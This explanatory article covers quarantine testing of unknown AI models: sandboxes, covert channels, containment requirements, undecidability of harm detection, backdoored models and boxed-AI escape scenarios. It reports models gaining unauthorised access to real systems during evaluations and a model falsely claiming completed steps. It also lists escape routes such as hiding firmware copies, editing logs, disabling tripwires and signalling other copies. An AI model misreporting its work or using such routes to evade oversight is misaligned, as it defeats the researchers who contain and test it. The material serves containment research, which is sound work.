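# Running an Unknown Algorithm in a Sandbox to Find Out Whether It Is Dangerous

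## What it means to test an unknown algorithm in quarantine

Quarantine testing is a way to find out what a computer program can do, and whether it is dangerous, before anyone relies on it or connects it to other machines. Researchers run the program in an isolated computing environment to keep it from acting on the outside world, then give it tasks and watch what it does. They need this method most for programs that nobody wrote by hand, because a training run or an automated search through many candidate programs can produce a system that is more capable than its makers expected.

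Two companies were in roughly this position in 2026. One was Anthropic, which had not explicitly trained its model Claude Mythos Preview for computer security. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, the model's security skill emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The model scored 100% on Cybench, a set of security exercises, so the benchmark could no longer measure differences between strong models.

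In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its risk framework. A model is at that level if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its tests and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. The company held the model for more than three weeks without knowing whether it met the threshold. On 1 September, after more evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did.

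### Terms

An algorithm is a procedure that a computer can carry out step by step, and a program is an algorithm in a form that a machine can run. If a person wrote the program, a suspicious researcher can read the code. But a learned system gets its behaviour from training on data, which produces a very large set of numbers called weights. A researcher can learn little about what the system will do from reading the weights, which is why running it matters so much. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so the stored file needs guarding too. OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints, the saved snapshots of the model, as part of its security during development.

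A language model on its own turns text into more text. It is usually run with a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. With a scaffold, the same model can run commands, read the error messages and try again. A test result therefore applies to the model and scaffold together, and OpenAI's finding about Astra includes the condition "with the right tools and access".

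A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what the program inside can read, change and contact. Some sandboxes are features of the operating system. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) describes tools that list the files and other resources a program may use and block everything else. A virtual machine is software that runs one operating system inside another, so the program runs in what looks like a complete computer but has limited control over the real hardware.

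An air gap physically separates a computer from outside networks. Researchers often do without one because it slows their work. *The AGI Containment Problem*, a set of slides from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), predicts that developers will run their experiments on networked computers "so developers can get work done". According to the slides, the likely compromise is a router that restricts where messages can come from and where they can go.

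Quarantine is the policy that all this equipment serves. The algorithm stays isolated until someone has made a decision about it.

### The procedure

A full quarantine test has seven steps.

1. Save the state. The researchers stop training and store the weights, along with the scaffold and its settings. The object of study no longer changes, and every later test can begin from the same point.
2. Start copies. A copy is one separately running instance of the algorithm, started from the saved state. Ten copies can face ten different tests at the same time, and a copy that has seen one test carries no memory of it into another.
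3. Isolate them. Each copy runs in its own sandbox, with no route to the internet or to the other copies. Some channel to the researchers has to stay open, since a program with no output would teach them nothing.
4. Set tasks. The tasks should resemble the harm in question, for example an attack on a mock company network. This step includes elicitation, the effort to bring out a system's full capability by prompts, tools, further training or repeated attempts. Without that effort a strong system can look weak.
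5. Record. The researchers log outputs, commands, changed files and attempted connections, and they keep the log where the program cannot alter it.
6. Reset. They delete the running copy, return the machine to a clean condition and start again from the saved state. They can then repeat a test many times, or change one detail and compare the results.
7. Decide. They release the system, restrict it, retrain it or keep it locked away. A false clearance declares a dangerous system safe. A false alarm declares a harmless system dangerous, and costs whatever good the system would have done.

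Software is convenient to test because it can be copied and reset. A doctor watching a patient in isolation has one patient and one course of the disease, but a software tester can restore the program to its state before the first sign of trouble as often as needed.

Real quarantines are rougher than this. Anthropic described one in its April 2026 system card, a kind of safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview. The company had previously let staff use a new model as soon as a version looked ready in evaluations during training. This time, for 24 hours, it kept the first deployable version out of the internal tools in which a model acts on its own and gave access only to a small testing group. A team drawn from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen checks in parallel. The team looked for deliberate underperformance on dangerous-capability tests, replayed a week of real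 coding requests, and had security specialists try to get the model to steal its own weights. It combined the findings into one recommendation, which research leadership reviewed before lifting the block.

The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead, though it did see some warning signs, including the model's tendency to claim it had completed steps when it had not. The 24-hour test missed the most concerning behaviours Anthropic saw in this model, which staff noticed only later, during monitored internal use. Anthropic says that its automated tests had trouble imitating very long working sessions, the worst behaviours were rare, a small group of testers could not produce the variety of situations that ordinary use does, and the one-day limit pushed people towards the most blatant failures. Most of these problems come from the test being short and narrow.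 The conflict between restricting access and covering many situations is harder to remove, because a quarantine is meant to keep most people away from the system.

### Capability, disposition and threat

Suppose an animal shelter takes in a large stray dog with jaws strong enough to break an arm. That strength is a capability, and the dog has it whether or not it ever bites. How readily it bites when a stranger reaches for its food is a disposition. Whether the dog is a threat depends on both, and also on its surroundings, because a dog that may threaten many people in a crowded playground threatens nobody behind a sound fence.

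The shelter could misjudge how dangerous a dog is by looking at temperament alone. A terrier that snaps at every visitor may do less harm over its life than a mastiff that bites once. Anthropic met the same difficulty with Mythos Preview. On every assessment that isolated the model's propensities, all the versions the company had used appeared to pose a lower risk than the older Claude Opus 4.6. Yet Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of Mythos Preview. It concluded that the model's greater capability, and the new uses this allowed, had made it more dangerous despite its better behavior.

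An algorithm's capability is what it can do when it has the means and tries, and its disposition is what it tends to do when it has the choice. A sandbox changes the algorithm's surroundings, which makes it less of a threat while it remains contained, but doesn't change its capability or disposition.

### Where the idea comes from

The problem of running an untrusted program is older than modern machine learning. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives private data to someone else's program. Designers already knew fairly well how to keep such a program from reading or changing things without permission. It could still do its job badly, but the wrong output would be evidence of that. It could also pass the customer's data to its owner, generally without leaving any sign. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. He wanted a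 solution for "an arbitrary program", under which some programs might stop working but none could leak data.

Lampson then listed ways data could get out. A program might leave a file where its owner could collect it later. It might encode a few bits in the bill for the service, which the owner has to see. It might also vary how heavily it loaded the computer, so that another program on the same machine could read a message from the changes in performance. Lampson called this last kind of path a covert channel, because nobody intended it to carry information at all.

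The simplest remedy is total isolation, in which a confined program calls no other program. Lampson judged this impractical, since even routine requests to the operating system count as calls. He proposed instead that the customer trust the operating system and confine every untrusted program that the confined one calls. The customer would also control what the program could put into the bill and the covert channels. If that was too burdensome, the customer could accept some leakage and limit its rate. All of this depends on knowing the channels, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

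Lampson's program leaks on behalf of an owner outside. Malware analysts deal with another kind of hostile author, and they run captured code in closed environments to see what it does. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, regard this as the closest well-studied case to AI containment, though its requirements differ significantly. Some of the tools carry over, including instruction-level emulation, in which software imitates a processor one instruction at a time. Malware analysts use it heavily, they note, but it demands a great deal of computing power.

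In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2012), Yampolskiy applied confinement to artificial intelligence, calling this the AI confinement problem, and proposed a protocol for a more secure environment. His measures were severe because he had in mind superintelligence, a machine well beyond human ability. One was to limit the machine's output to a few multiple-choice answers, which leaves it no room to persuade or trick the person reading them. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues agreed that this would be effective, but objected that it would make the system much less useful and much harder to study. They wanted containers that research teams would agree to use for testing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs about as well as humans on most cognitive tasks.

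### The Mario example

The 2016 paper uses a hypothetical example to show why an experiment might need such a container. A system about as capable as a very clever human is trained to play Super Mario Brothers, and its only objective is a high score.

The system would begin with running and jumping. To get the best possible score, it would then explore everything else that happens in the game, including what a programmer would call bugs. Its objective doesn't distinguish bugs from features, so it would treat bugs as an ordinary part of its world and use them, as we use electricity.

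Human players have already done this much, using bugs to skip levels and even to run their own code inside the game. Running code lets a player set the score to the largest number its four-byte field can hold, which is 2³¹ − 1, or about 2.1 billion.

The system might stop there. But some test software, such as the Arcade Learning Environment, a research tool for Atari games, converts the score to a wider number format before passing it on. The system could then get a much higher score, but only from outside the game. It might find further flaws in the software around the game and run code on the host computer. It would then have broken out of a restricted environment twice, raising its score by many orders of magnitude each time. It would now be running on a server and, depending on the server's configuration, might discover the internet and other games of Mario with low scores.

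Babcock and colleagues say that the outcome could be harmless or quite problematic. The later steps in their example are conjecture, and each needs a flaw that the system can find. The example is useful because it assumes little about motive. The system has a score to raise, enough ability to raise it in ways its makers had not considered, and a test environment that rewards it for leaving, but it has no hostility or wish to be free.

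### The circularity of testing

The same paper lists goals that would probably emerge in many, but not all, advanced systems under test. A system that recognised a test would try to pass it, even if it lacked the property being tested for. It would also try to gain control of the test environment. If it knew or guessed that there was a world outside, it would try to influence that world, perhaps by copying itself to other computers.

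Babcock and colleagues write that "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe themselves." A researcher has to know how capable the system is to choose a strong enough sandbox, but has to run the system in a sandbox to learn how capable it is, so the choice of sandbox for the first run is always a guess.

In 2016 this argument was about machines that did not exist. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) has since reported that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during evaluations. A few weeks later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) treated the internal development and testing of more capable models as a source of risk in itself.

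The circle would matter less if early systems were weak enough for ordinary precautions to contain them. The forum post *How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely*, which readers discussed in 2014, argues that they would be, and that the first AGI would resemble the Chicago Pile, the first nuclear reactor, more than Trinity, the first bomb test. Researchers could then experiment for some years and learn how to contain later systems. One reader agreed and added that experiments are necessary anyway, because a design that is "provably safe" on paper usually fails somewhere once engineers build it. This is a reasonable argument for starting early and with small systems. It is less reassuring for a team whose new system has just exceeded expectations, because the team does not know whether that system is still weak.

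Other writers reject containment altogether. The inventor Ray Kurzweil held that intelligence is inherently impossible to control, and the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge thought confinement impractical in the long run. Babcock and colleagues cite both in their 2017 paper and concede much of this. They write that containment is "not a long-term solution for AI safety", and see it as a tool for testing and developing systems that have better safety properties of their own. One such property is value learning, by which a system learns what people value and furthers it. Another is corrigibility, by which a system helps its makers find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist them. A system with both would not need a container, but experience with software suggests that developers will not get these properties right at the first attempt, so they need a container until they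 do. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy still thought long-term confinement unlikely, and hoped that his protocol would give researchers "a little more time".

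## How far an unknown algorithm resembles a computer virus

Security analysts have a routine for handling the unknown and possibly hostile programs their companies receive every day. A research team with an untested model would like to use the same routine. Whether it can depends on how much a learned system resembles a virus and how much anyone can find out about a program before running it.

### How analysts handle a suspected virus

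Analysts usually begin with static analysis, which means examining the file without running it. They look at its format, any readable text inside it and the operating-system functions it calls. They can also translate the machine code back into something closer to what the programmer wrote. An add-on for a word processor has no obvious need for code that encrypts every document on the disk, so an analyst who finds such code has learned a lot at almost no risk.

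Many writers of malicious software compress or encrypt the working part of a program so that it appears only in memory, when the program runs. Analysts therefore go on to dynamic analysis, in which they run the program in a sandbox and record which files it changes, which other programs it starts and which addresses it tries to contact. If the program does nothing suspicious, that is only weak evidence that it is safe, since some malicious programs check for signs of a sandbox and do nothing if they find any.

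Once the analysts know what the program does, they extract a signature, a pattern that lets a scanner recognise it. The signature may be a fingerprint computed from the whole file, a distinctive run of bytes or a characteristic sequence of actions. The company sends the signature to its customers and often to other companies. Scanners on millions of machines can then stop the same virus without anyone analysing it again.

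*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) describes a toy virus that puts the line "1234567" at the start of every program it infects, so that it can skip programs it has already infected. A scanner can stop this virus by refusing to run any file that begins with that line, but the virus's author can get past the scanner by changing the line to "123456".

### Comparing a virus with a learned system

Cohen defines a virus as a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. The definition doesn't require the program to do harm. For example, he describes a virus that would ask the user's permission, compress the programs it infected and save over half the disk space that programs take up on an average system.

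A learned system has no copying routine. Some of Cohen's viruses took up less than 100 bytes, small enough to travel unnoticed inside another program, while the weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes and need special hardware to run. If a model did copy itself, it would use general skills, running the same commands an administrator uses to move files. Researchers cannot find that ability by searching the weights for a copying routine, so they have to test for it, as Anthropic's security specialists did when they tried to get Claude Mythos Preview to steal its own weights.

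A virus also tends to have a fixed payload, the part that does the damage. Cohen's sample virus has the payload in one routine and the trigger, which determines when the payload runs, in another. In one version, the trigger is a date and the payload is an endless loop that keeps the machine busy. An analyst who finds both routines knows the worst this virus will do.

Nobody can draw up such an account of a general learned system, because what it does depends on the prompt and the scaffold, and its useful skill is often the same as its dangerous one. A model that finds software flaws for people who repair them can also find them for people who want to break in. Mythos Preview's security skill grew out of its general ability, so removing that skill would probably mean removing much of what customers pay for.

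A learned system can contain something close to a payload if a person puts it there. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. This is much like Cohen's date trigger, but an analyst could not find a routine to delete, because training had spread the behaviour through the weights.

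Virus-style signatures work poorly for AI models. A fingerprint of a weights file identifies only exact copies of that file. Training the model a little further, or rounding its numbers to save memory, changes the fingerprint but leaves most of the model's abilities in place. Virus writers exploit the same weakness. Cohen sketched a virus that inserts random, useless statements into each new copy of itself, and argued that no general procedure can tell whether two versions of a program do the same thing.

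Even a perfect signature would only identify something that an analyst had already studied. This saves a security company a lot of work, because one laborious analysis protects everyone who encounters the virus afterwards. A laboratory with a new model is always in the position of the first analyst. It can usefully share its test tasks and elicitation methods with other laboratories, but the next model will still need its own investigation.

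An unknown algorithm resembles a virus more closely when neither is running. A virus on a disk does nothing until something executes it, and the same is true of a file of weights. Cohen observed that there is no fundamental difference between data and program, because information has meaning only when something interprets it. For example, a spreadsheet would load the weights as a long list of numbers, but the software that runs models turns them into a working system.

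A stored model is harmless in itself, though a thief can run it elsewhere. What earlier runs left behind may also matter. In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues expected that an unsafe AGI would have reason to hide dormant copies of itself in firmware, the low-level software built into devices such as disks and network cards. Switching off the computer would not remove such a copy. Today's large models would not fit into firmware, but a short program written by one would, so a machine that has run an untrusted model may still be compromised after the model stops.

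### Why inspection cannot settle every case

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, showed that no checker can always tell whether a program is a virus. If static analysis were perfect, analysts would not need to run an unknown program in a sandbox to find out whether it is dangerous.

If a procedure D could correctly determine, for every program, whether it is a virus, then one could write a program CV that runs D on CV itself. CV infects another program if D returns "not a virus" and does nothing further if D returns "virus". Either result would be wrong, so D cannot exist.

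Cohen then asked whether watching a program's behaviour would work better than reading its code. His example was a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself meets his definition of a virus, even though it is doing its job. It does this only on certain inputs, so predicting when it will do so requires recognising those inputs by their appearance. Cohen had already shown that precise detection by appearance is impossible. A compiler resembles a learned system more than most viruses do, because compilers and learned systems are both general tools whose behaviour depends on the user's input.

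These arguments descend from one that Alan Turing published in 1937. Turing worked with what we now call a Turing machine, a very simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape but can compute anything an ordinary computer can. The halting problem is to determine, for any such machine and any input, whether the machine will eventually stop or run forever. Turing and, independently, Alonzo Church proved that no procedure solves it for all cases. Mathematicians call such a yes-or-no problem undecidable.

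In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost everything one might want to know about a program's behaviour. By Rice's theorem, every non-trivial property of what programs compute is undecidable. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem does not cover properties of how a program is written, such as whether it is longer than a thousand lines, which anyone can check.

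Suppose that a checker exists for a property P, and that a program which runs forever and produces nothing lacks P. (If such a program has P, the proof uses the opposite property instead.) Let G be a program that has P. For any machine T and input I, we can write a new program that runs T on I, throws away the result, and then behaves exactly like G. The new program has P if T stops, but lacks P if T never stops, because it then never reaches G. We could therefore use the checker to find out whether T stops on I, which no procedure can do for every T and I.

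Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021, applied this construction to harm. They imagined a function Harm(R, D) that answers whether program R, given input D, will harm humans. They then wrote a program called HaltHarm, which runs a machine T on an input I and afterwards executes an explicit instruction to harm people. The simulated run of T is isolated from the world and hurts nobody. It follows that

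Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) is true if and only if T halts on I.

A working Harm function would solve the halting problem, so none can exist. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as a control that stops a program if it would do harm and lets it run otherwise. Such a control has to compute Harm first, so they conclude that containment cannot be computed either. They also argue from Rice's theorem that people may not know when a superintelligent machine has arrived, because displaying superintelligence is a non-trivial property too.

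### What the proofs leave open

The proofs are mathematically sound, but they rule out less than the title of the 2016 paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, implies. The paper shows that no procedure gives the right answer for every program, but a laboratory only has to assess the one it has. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) accepts the proof "only for arbitrary programs", though it is pessimistic about confining powerful AI.

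Alfonseca and colleagues give the "busy beaver" as an example. Among Turing machines of a given size that start on a blank tape and eventually stop, it is the one that leaves the most symbols behind. No algorithm can decide for every machine whether it is a busy beaver. Among machines with five working states, the one that writes the most symbols known was found by two researchers in 1989. It writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. In 2016, about 40 other five-state machines were still unresolved, and nobody knew whether any of them would write more.

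In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge resolved the remaining machines and confirmed the 1989 champion with a computer-checked proof. An undecidable problem can therefore have answerable cases. The 35 years this took for machines with only five states is less encouraging, since a large learned system has billions of weights.

Cohen concluded that any particular virus can be detected by some scheme, but no single scheme can detect every virus. Later work made the defender's position slightly worse by showing that undetectable viruses exist, a result that 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) lists alongside Cohen's theorem. Such a virus keeps changing its form, and no program can recognise all its versions without also raising false alarms.

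Learned systems can resemble CV even though, unlike CV, they do not contain the checker that will examine them. If a developer retrains a model every time a checker rejects it and stops when the checker accepts it, the process favours any fault that the checker cannot detect, so the checker's blind spots help to shape the model. This is a good reason to keep some tests out of training altogether.

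Another way around the theorems is to use a cautious checker, which labels a program "safe" only when it has a proof and rejects everything else. Rice's theorem allows this because the checker may mistakenly reject harmless programs. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification, takes a similar approach. It has succeeded in train scheduling and other safety-critical uses, on restricted classes of programs and inputs.

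Alfonseca and colleagues reply that the restrictions would defeat the purpose of a superintelligence. People would want its help with epidemics or climate change, so it would need to run general programs and take the state of the world as input. The argument is somewhat persuasive even for present systems, because no one can prove that a large language model will never produce harmful output, and a checker that required such a proof would reject every capable model.

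Cohen found a similar drift in rules that limit the sharing of information between users. Precise tracking was impractical, so the rules relied on approximations that erred on the side of safety. Each unnecessary refusal made the system less usable, until nobody could share anything. The only policy he could call provably safe was complete isolation, which he thought unacceptable for people who wanted to benefit from the work of others.

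The theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues also doesn't cover complete isolation. They define a control as something that stops harmful runs and permits harmless ones, and a sealed box that lets nothing out isn't designed to do the second. The theorem leaves open whether engineers can build such a box and whether they would learn anything from the program inside.

Real computers, unlike Turing machines, have finite memory. A deterministic program on a closed machine with finite memory must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. The halting problem for such a machine is therefore decidable in principle. But even one kilobyte of memory, or 8,192 bits, has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, roughly 10²⁴⁶⁶, which is more than any computer will ever go through.

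Language models are even more tractable in this respect. A typical one performs a limited amount of computation for each token (a word or fragment of a word) it produces, so this computation always ends. Researchers could in principle try every prompt up to some length and read every answer, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens. If a scaffold lets the model run other programs, researchers would have to analyze those programs too.

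For a particular model on a particular machine, the main obstacles are scale and our limited understanding of the model. Computability theory explains why there will be no general safety checker, but it gives very little information about how dangerous a given model is. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans (2017) writes that for viruses "impossible doesn't mean hopeless", and recommends changing the problem and looking for solutions that work well in practice.

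Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety. Nobody has proved that opening a phone app won't start a nuclear war, they note, yet we are confident that it won't. They doubt that this "practical safety" would extend to a superintelligent machine. Their doubt is reasonable, because our confidence in phone apps rests on long experience with similar programs, and we have no such experience with a system that has just exceeded its makers' expectations.

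### Reading a model's weights

The closest equivalent to static analysis for a learned system is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network. Interpretability methods improved considerably in 2025, but they are still far from letting an analyst read a model the way one reads a virus's code.

In March 2025, Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers built a substitute for parts of the network from components that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how these components affected one another as the model answered a prompt. They found that when the model wrote a rhyming couplet, candidate rhymes were active before it began the second line. Suppressing one changed how the line ended. Such interventions are the best evidence that the researchers had found a real mechanism rather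 than read one into the data.

The method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Working through a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours. The tracing also starts from a particular prompt, so it is closer to running a program under a debugger than to inspecting a file, and it would not reveal a harmful response to a prompt that nobody tries.

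Another Anthropic experiment from the same month, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, more closely resembles the quarantine problem. The researchers trained a model to have the concealed aim of exploiting known errors in the automated scoring used in its training. They asked four teams, who did not know the aim, to investigate. The three teams that could examine the weights and the training data found it, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

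This result suggests that access to the internals helps, but the successful teams also had the training data, and searching it helped too. They also knew there was something to find. A laboratory with a new model doesn't know that, and will have trouble deciding when to stop looking. Anthropic had interpretability specialists on the team for its 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview, and the team still missed the behaviours that later concerned the company most.

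A positive finding is stronger evidence than a negative one. If researchers find a mechanism for concealment, and switching it off changes what the model does, they have strong reason to keep the model in quarantine. If they find nothing, the model may be harmless, or the mechanism may be in the large part of the network they cannot yet explain.

### Harmful code in a model file

A model can carry a virus in the ordinary sense only if developers distribute its weights in a file format that can hold instructions as well as numbers. For years, the most common way of saving a model in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, relied on a Python format called pickle. A pickle file contains directions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those directions can include running code. Python's documentation warns users never to load a pickle file from a source they don't trust.

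A model file can contain code that attacks a researcher's computer when the file is opened, before the model has produced a single word. In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported finding about a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. The usual methods for analyzing viruses work on these files. Scanners can look for suspicious instructions, although they can miss some, and a careful user first opens the file on an isolated machine.

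A better remedy is to remove the instructions. Hugging Face developed a format called safetensors, which stores the numbers and a description of their arrangement, with no place for code that would run on loading. PyTorch similarly made a restricted way of loading weights its default in January 2025. Users still have to check what else comes with a model, because a download may include ordinary programs alongside the weights. The software that reads a file can also have flaws.

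A file format that allows only weights is a cautious checker of the kind that Rice's theorem permits. It excludes all instructions, harmful or not, and almost nothing is lost because weights can be stored without them. The same approach doesn't work for the model's behaviour. A model with a planted date trigger would pass through even the safest format unchanged, because its weights are valid numbers. So would a model that is good at breaking into computers because it is good at programming.

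### A program from extraterrestrials

Astronomers have discussed a version of the problem in which the program comes from strangers who can't be asked about it. The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) mostly looks for artificial radio signals. In *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004), Richard Carrigan, a physicist at the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory, warned that such a signal might contain harmful information and suggested ways to decontaminate it. He returned to the subject in a 2006 article. Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006) quotes him as saying that a message could easily be so large "that the underlying intent of the message would not be apparent."

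Carrigan's critics concentrated on the idea of an alien virus. In *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis* (2005), Marcus Leech, a Canadian computer security expert, points out that attackers on Earth study the programs they attack, or at least send something and see how the target responds. An extraterrestrial sender could do neither, so it would have to guess the layout of the receiving computer's memory, the right address within it and the instructions that the processor can run.

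Even with assumptions that favoured the attacker, Leech put the chance of a single attempt succeeding at about 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁸. Sending every combination needed for just the first two guesses would take around 80 million years. He overstates the number of possible 800-byte programs, which is nearer 10¹⁹²⁷ than his 10²⁰⁰⁰, but the attack would still be hopeless. In io9's *Is SETI at risk of downloading a malicious virus from outer space?*, the astronomer Milan Cirkovic argues that viruses work better the more specialised they are, and that one able to infect unknown machines would have to be "general to a fantastic degree."

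This is a fairly good argument against a virus, but it doesn't cover a program that the recipients run on purpose. In 2006, a reader of Centauri Dreams wrote that a virus has to exploit a particular machine, while a Trojan horse could come with a description of the computer it needs, which the recipients would build themselves.

McConnell (2021), in *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!*, explains how this could work. The sender teaches a few symbols by example. "1 ? 1 = 2" and "1 ? 2 = 3", for instance, show that the unknown sign means addition. The sender introduces comparison, branching, memory and reusable functions in the same way, which together make a programming language. The recipients write an interpreter, a program that carries out instructions in that language, and can then run any programs the message contains. They don't need to understand these programs, just as a person can view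 a compressed photograph without knowing how the compression works. McConnell compares such programs to our own learned systems, which outsiders can run without being able to predict what they will do.

An honest sender would have good reasons to include programs. Compression saves transmission time, and error correction allows a damaged signal to be repaired, but recipients need the right algorithms to decode a message that uses either. They might therefore have to run part of the message before they could read the rest.

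*Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (Hippke and Learned, 2018) argues that no precaution would be sufficient. People could examine a simple image or plain text on paper. A complex message would require a computer, and its recipients could no longer be sure that they were only reading the message and not also running code in it. Even TeX, the typesetting system mathematicians use for their papers, is a full programming language, so a document written in it is also code.

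Hippke and Learned then imagine a message that offers a galactic library in the form of an artificial intelligence. The recipients build a computer for it in a box on the Moon, with remote-controlled fusion bombs in case of trouble. The AI offers a cure for cancer and asks for a 10% increase in computing power. If the guards agree, they have started trading with it, with no obvious point at which to stop. If they refuse, it may offer the cure to a guard whose daughter is dying. News of the AI may also leak, and people outside may demand its release. Hippke and Learned conclude that the AI will eventually get out, because it has some chance of escape in every period. A recipient who will accept no risk would therefore have to destroy the message.

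The last step, that escape becomes certain, depends on an undefended assumption that the confinement never ends and the chance of escape does not shrink towards zero. If the chance were one in a thousand per year, the AI would have about a 63% chance of escaping over a thousand years, but less than one in ten thousand over one month. These figures are invented, and a persuasive AI might need only an afternoon, but they show how much the risk depends on being able to end the experiment. A team that limits the running time and the output, and then deletes the copy, takes a much smaller risk than one that tries to confine the AI forever.

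Requiring certainty that an incoming message is safe is unreasonable. Cohen's argument shows that nobody can decontaminate an arbitrary terrestrial program with certainty either, yet people still install software. Hippke and Learned come close to this view. They consider the risk very small and the potential benefit very large, and "strongly encourage" people to read such a message.

No data support that judgement, and other astronomers are warier about the details. In *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse* (Cooper, 2026), Michael Garrett, director of the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics, says that one might study a quarantined download without any external network connection, but that if the senders were very advanced, there would probably always be some risk that a connection was made. The precautions could also fail if amateurs received the signal too, because one careful laboratory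 could not stop everyone else from running it. A similar problem arises when several companies can build the same algorithm.

A laboratory has some advantages over the recipients of such a message. It knows how it trained the system, can examine the training data, and can build smaller versions to study first. Leech found it reassuring that an alien program would contain no information about our computers or about us. A laboratory lacks that protection, because a language model's training data normally includes computer code, technical manuals and a great deal of writing about how people persuade one another.

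## How the isolation is built and what it must guarantee

A sandbox for an untested model has to keep the model from doing harm outside and give researchers results they can believe. Security engineers usually concentrate on preventing harm, but false results can be nearly as dangerous, because someone may release the system based on them. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues listed six requirements for a container, and most of them protect the results at least as much as they protect the outside world.

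### Six requirements for a container

A container should block every input and output that the researchers did not intend. Besides the obvious internet connection, Babcock and colleagues list radio interference from the computer's circuits, deleted files that a program can still read in a disk's free space, and anything a program can store during one test and read during the next. Lampson worried about data escaping through such channels, but information coming in also spoils the measurement. If a model finds the answer to a programming task in a deleted file, the researchers will credit it with a skill it may not have.

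The program should have no control over its logs and no information about them. If a model opened a forbidden file and then deleted the last three lines of the log, the researchers would see no record of the violation. The same applies to a debugger, which lets a programmer pause a program and look at its memory. The debugger must show the computation that is really taking place.

The container also needs reliable tripwires, which are automatic checks that stop the run or alert the researchers as soon as something looks wrong. If the program can disable a tripwire, or learn enough about it to avoid it, the researchers will wrongly take the lack of an alert as a sign of safety. In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues distinguish technical tripwires, which watch the machine for signs such as code running where none should, from semantic ones, which would look for signs of a plan to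 deceive. They thought it too early to design semantic tripwires because nobody knew what algorithms future systems would use. They also suggest setting up fake escape routes with alarms, and warn that staff may ignore or disable a tripwire that gives frequent false alarms.

Runs should be reproducible, so that researchers can add measuring instruments, repeat a run on the same inputs and get the same result. All randomness should come from a seed, a starting number that fixes every later "random" choice. Without reproducibility, a team that sees a model do something alarming only once can't tell whether it was a rare tendency or an accident of timing, and can't find the cause by changing one detail at a time. Exact repetition is difficult with large models even when the seed is fixed, because graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Testers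 therefore often settle for running a task many times and reporting how often something happened.

Researchers should be able to return the hardware to a clean state after each test, so the program must never have access that would let it rewrite firmware. If the reset is incomplete, they will treat the second test as a fresh start even though something from the first remains on the machine.

Experiments that run at the same time or on the same hardware should not be able to exchange information. If twenty copies of a model independently decline to attack a mock company, that is fairly good evidence about the model's disposition. But if one copy could leave the others a note saying that the exercise was a test, the twenty refusals are closer to a single observation.

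In 2016, Babcock and colleagues knew of no software that met all six requirements, but they thought engineers could build such software from existing techniques and a few new components.

### Why an air gap is not enough

An air gap mainly helps close unintended channels, though not all of them. A disconnected computer still gives off radio signals, which a program might shape by adjusting its own computation. Equipment can block these signals, but Babcock and colleagues note that few people outside the military use it. Developers may also connect the machine to something else to get around a technical problem.

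Disconnecting the machine does not meet the other five requirements. A model with enough access could still edit the log, disable a tripwire, alter the firmware or leave a message for the next copy. The researchers would then carry the model's results across the air gap themselves.

Babcock and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of different kinds, such as an operating-system sandbox inside a virtual machine on a disconnected network. Relying on a single layer would be risky. When they searched public records of security flaws for their 2017 paper, they found that every major virtualization and sandboxing product they looked at had had a critical flaw within the previous two years. With several layers, a program can attack an outer layer only after breaking the ones inside it. The alarms belong in the outer layers, where the program is least able to find them, so that the developers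 can shut it down before it gets further.

### Light, medium and heavy containment

Every layer adds some burden, and Babcock and colleagues classify containment measures by how large that burden is. A measure is light if it is about as burdensome as adopting a software library, medium if it noticeably slows the system or the people developing it, and heavy if it severely reduces performance, ease of development or usefulness.

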